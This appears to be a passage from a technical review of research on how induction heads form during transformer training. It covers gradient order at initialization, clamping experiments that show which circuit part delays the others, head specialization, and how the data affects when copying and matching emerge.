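Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, study the gradient near initialization to find out when weights begin to change in attention-only transformers of any depth. They criticize earlier work for training components one after another or freezing some of them, and question how well its conclusions apply to language models in practice. They analyze training on natural text, where gradient descent on the full dataset updates all weights together, starting from zero or small random values.

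After s steps at learning rate η, each group of weights is approximately a fixed matrix or vector of text statistics multiplied by a growing factor.

| Weights | Growing factor, for large s | Value at sη = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | sη | 0.03 |
| Value matrices | (sη)²/2 | 0.00045 |
| Attention weights | (sη)⁴/8 | 0.0000001 |

With zero initialization, the first training step changes only the output matrix. To leading order, the value matrices start to change at the second step and the attention weights at the third. This order supports the trigger-token analysis by Bietti and colleagues, in which the output matrix is also learned first, although they froze the value matrices.

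The theorem doesn't predict whether copying or matching forms first, because its approximation is the same in every layer. Both attention layers begin to move at the same time, towards the same associations. Unlike in several of the simplified models, the first layer can start learning before matching forms, because the residual stream of a standard transformer also carries that layer's output directly to the output matrix.

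This agreement between layers may not last long. The theorem's informal statement requires a learning rate of at least 1/T, where T is the sequence length, and limits the product sη. For two layers and T = 256, it covers at most ten steps. In experiments on natural text, the learned weights stayed close to the predicted ones beyond the early stage, but Im and colleagues expect the layers to develop differently as training continues. The study therefore describes the start of joint training, long before an induction head is visible.

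### Holding parts of the circuit at their finished state

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervene during training to find which component is holding back the others, because observing an ordinary run can't show this. In a method they call clamping, they force part of the circuit to behave as if it had already finished learning, train the remaining parts, and compare the loss curves.

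Clamping is an experimental counterpart of freezing, but it holds a component at its finished state, whereas the causal-structure proof first freezes the second layer near its starting point. A clamped component therefore gives the others a strong learning signal from the start. The run with finished first-layer copying is the closest match to a staged proof, since it resembles the proof's second stage.

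Each sequence in these experiments has two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model has to output that class's label. The standard version has 50 image classes and five labels, which the researchers pair at random, giving 78,400 different training sequences. The transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each and 64-dimensional vectors. Singh and colleagues trained it with Adam at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, using 32 sequences per step. A separate, frozen image network turned the characters into vectors.

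In ordinary training, accuracy first stalled at about 50%, because the model chose between the two labels in the sequence without finding the right one. The loss then fell rapidly and accuracy reached 99.99%. To explain this drop, Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into first-layer copying, second-layer matching and an output step that turns the attended label into a prediction. (They call the last part "copy", but it corresponds to the output weight in the model by Muşat and colleagues.)

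| Held at its finished state | Left to learn | Loss curve | Approximate length of the rapid drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then drop | 200,000 |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Similar to ordinary training | Similar |
| First-layer copying | Matching and output step | Sharper drop | 75,000 |
| Output step | Copying and matching | Short plateau, then drop | 50,000 |
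| Copying and output step | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential | No separate drop |
| Copying and matching | Output step | Smooth exponential | No separate drop |

The main text gives these lengths in iterations, but they are probably counts of training sequences. According to the appendix, a standard run used a million sequences, which is only about 31,000 steps at 32 sequences per step.

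As in the two-weight toy model, a part learns smoothly if the others already work, but when parts have to learn together, the loss plateaus and then drops. Singh and colleagues make the same point with a toy model of three vectors. Near zero, moving all three by a small amount ε reduces the loss by order ε³, compared with ε² for two vectors, so the plateau is longer.

Giving the model the right previous-token attention made little difference by itself, because the first layer still had to write the copied information into the residual stream and the second layer still had to learn to read and use it. A visible attention pattern is therefore weak evidence that first-layer copying is complete.

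Some clamps also simplify the task, so the lengths in the table don't rank the parts fairly. Clamping the output step rules out every label that isn't in the sequence, so the model starts with only two labels to choose from. Clamping first-layer copying gives the second layer the copied and original information separately, whereas an ordinary residual stream mixes them.

### What clamping reveals about order

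Clamping shows how quickly one part can learn when the others are already in place, but the parts may form in a different order in ordinary training. None of the reported runs leaves first-layer copying as the only part to learn, so none corresponds directly to the first stage of the causal-structure proof.

Checkpoints from an ordinary run give more direct evidence about order. At each checkpoint, Singh and colleagues measured the loss that remained after giving the second layer perfect attention, which isolates the output step. They separately corrected only the previous-token attention, which leaves a larger group of components: first-layer copying, matching and the output step. The output step was learned sooner than the larger group. This agrees with the output-first order in the models by Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues, but only weakly confirms it, because the larger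 group includes the output step and could hardly have finished before it. The comparison also doesn't separate copying from matching.

The checkpoint curves also dropped suddenly for both groups, although the output step learned smoothly when the rest of the circuit was fixed in its finished state. A component's progress can look abrupt in an ordinary run because the other components are changing its learning signal.

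Fixing weights instead of activations gave a misleading picture. Singh and colleagues took finished first-layer weights from three runs with different random starts and trained new second layers on top of them. A second layer learned much faster when its random start came from the same run as the first layer. All the first layers could copy, but they wrote the information in different directions in the residual stream, which some second layers could read less easily. Many staged proofs avoid this problem by giving stored copies a fixed place, but in a standard transformer the second stage can have different starting points even after the first layer has finished.

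### Several heads, and other circuits

With eight heads per layer, the trained circuit had much more overlap among its heads than the one in the proofs. All eight second-layer heads behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. The strongest one could solve 98% of the examples by itself, but removing it reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and different second-layer heads used different combinations of them.

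Some of this redundancy sped up training. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active from the beginning, the model still learned the task whichever head they chose, but it took longer. The order in which heads emerged in the full model didn't match how fast each learned on its own. For example, the head that emerged second was the third slowest in the single-head runs.

The first layer also helped the output step by changing the information that the second layer retrieved, a role that the two-layer proofs mostly omit. When the researchers kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed, removing the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%, but removing the other five first-layer heads, which mainly served this role, reduced it to 34%. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, possibly because it interfered with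 this role.

Training can also produce a different circuit. With only two possible labels, a head in some runs attended to the wrong label and subtracted it from the prediction. When Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend to the wrong label in a task with more labels, the model could still learn the task this way. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that joint training has produced the usual induction head. Their main findings about the three parts held across five random starts, though the exact heads and timing varied.

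*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies how heads within a single attention layer come to attend to different tokens. In its task, each token depends on the previous twelve, which are divided into three groups of four that differ in importance. The rule is the same for every sequence, so the task requires no matching. In a three-head model, all the heads first attended mainly to the most important group. About 30% of the way through the plotted run, one head had moved to the second group, and by the end each head attended to a different group.

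In Chen and colleagues' three-stage proof, by contrast, the heads start out assigned to different distances and never compete for the same parent. Comparisons with simpler predictors suggest that Yüksel and colleagues' model learned each attention pattern together with the matrix that turns the attended tokens into predictions. Training those components in separate stages would impose an order that didn't appear in ordinary training.

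Smaller random differences between heads at the start slowed learning, and with no differences the heads stayed identical and learned only the most important group. When all the groups were equally important, the model learned one group and then the other two together. Yüksel and colleagues found the same shift from shared to separate patterns with different optimizers, but a one-layer model can't show whether Adam changes the order of copying and matching. They proved parts of this account for gradient flow on a simpler regression task, with heads that start almost identical.

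In several versions of the model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), two heads began with overlapping roles and specialized later. The overlapping stage disappeared when the researchers removed layer normalization and kept weight decay.

### Which part the data delays

More varied data can slow different parts of the same circuit, depending on what varies. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, the rapid drop in loss came later. With the other parts clamped to their finished state, matching took longer to learn but the output step did not. Increasing the number of labels made the output step much slower to learn and left matching about as fast as before. Bietti and colleagues had suggested a similar division based on recall scores in the trigger-token task, and clamping gives stronger evidence for it. The part that finishes last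 in ordinary training may therefore depend on whether the data contain many items to match or many answers to produce.

In some data, induction heads don't form at all. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* includes an experiment on artificial text with natural word-pair frequencies, varying how often a token repeats an earlier one and how reliably the same token follows it again. When 10% of tokens were such repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. In the fitted model, reliability had more than twice as much effect as repetition frequency.

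The amount of data can also determine whether a model learns to copy, however long it trains. The one-layer model by Yüksel and colleagues learned fewer groups from smaller datasets. With 600 samples, it gave little attention to the least important group even after it had begun to overfit.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derive a sharper change for a single attention layer that has to copy the previous token. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and the prior distribution over weights. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from nearly uniform attention to copying at about 300 training examples, while with linear attention, which has no softmax, copying develops gradually. The predictions agreed with both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam.

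This transition occurs as the amount of data increases, not over training time, so it doesn't show how long copying takes to learn or whether it is learned before matching. But the change is abrupt even though the model has no second attention layer, so a sudden improvement in copying doesn't show that second-layer matching has just begun to work.
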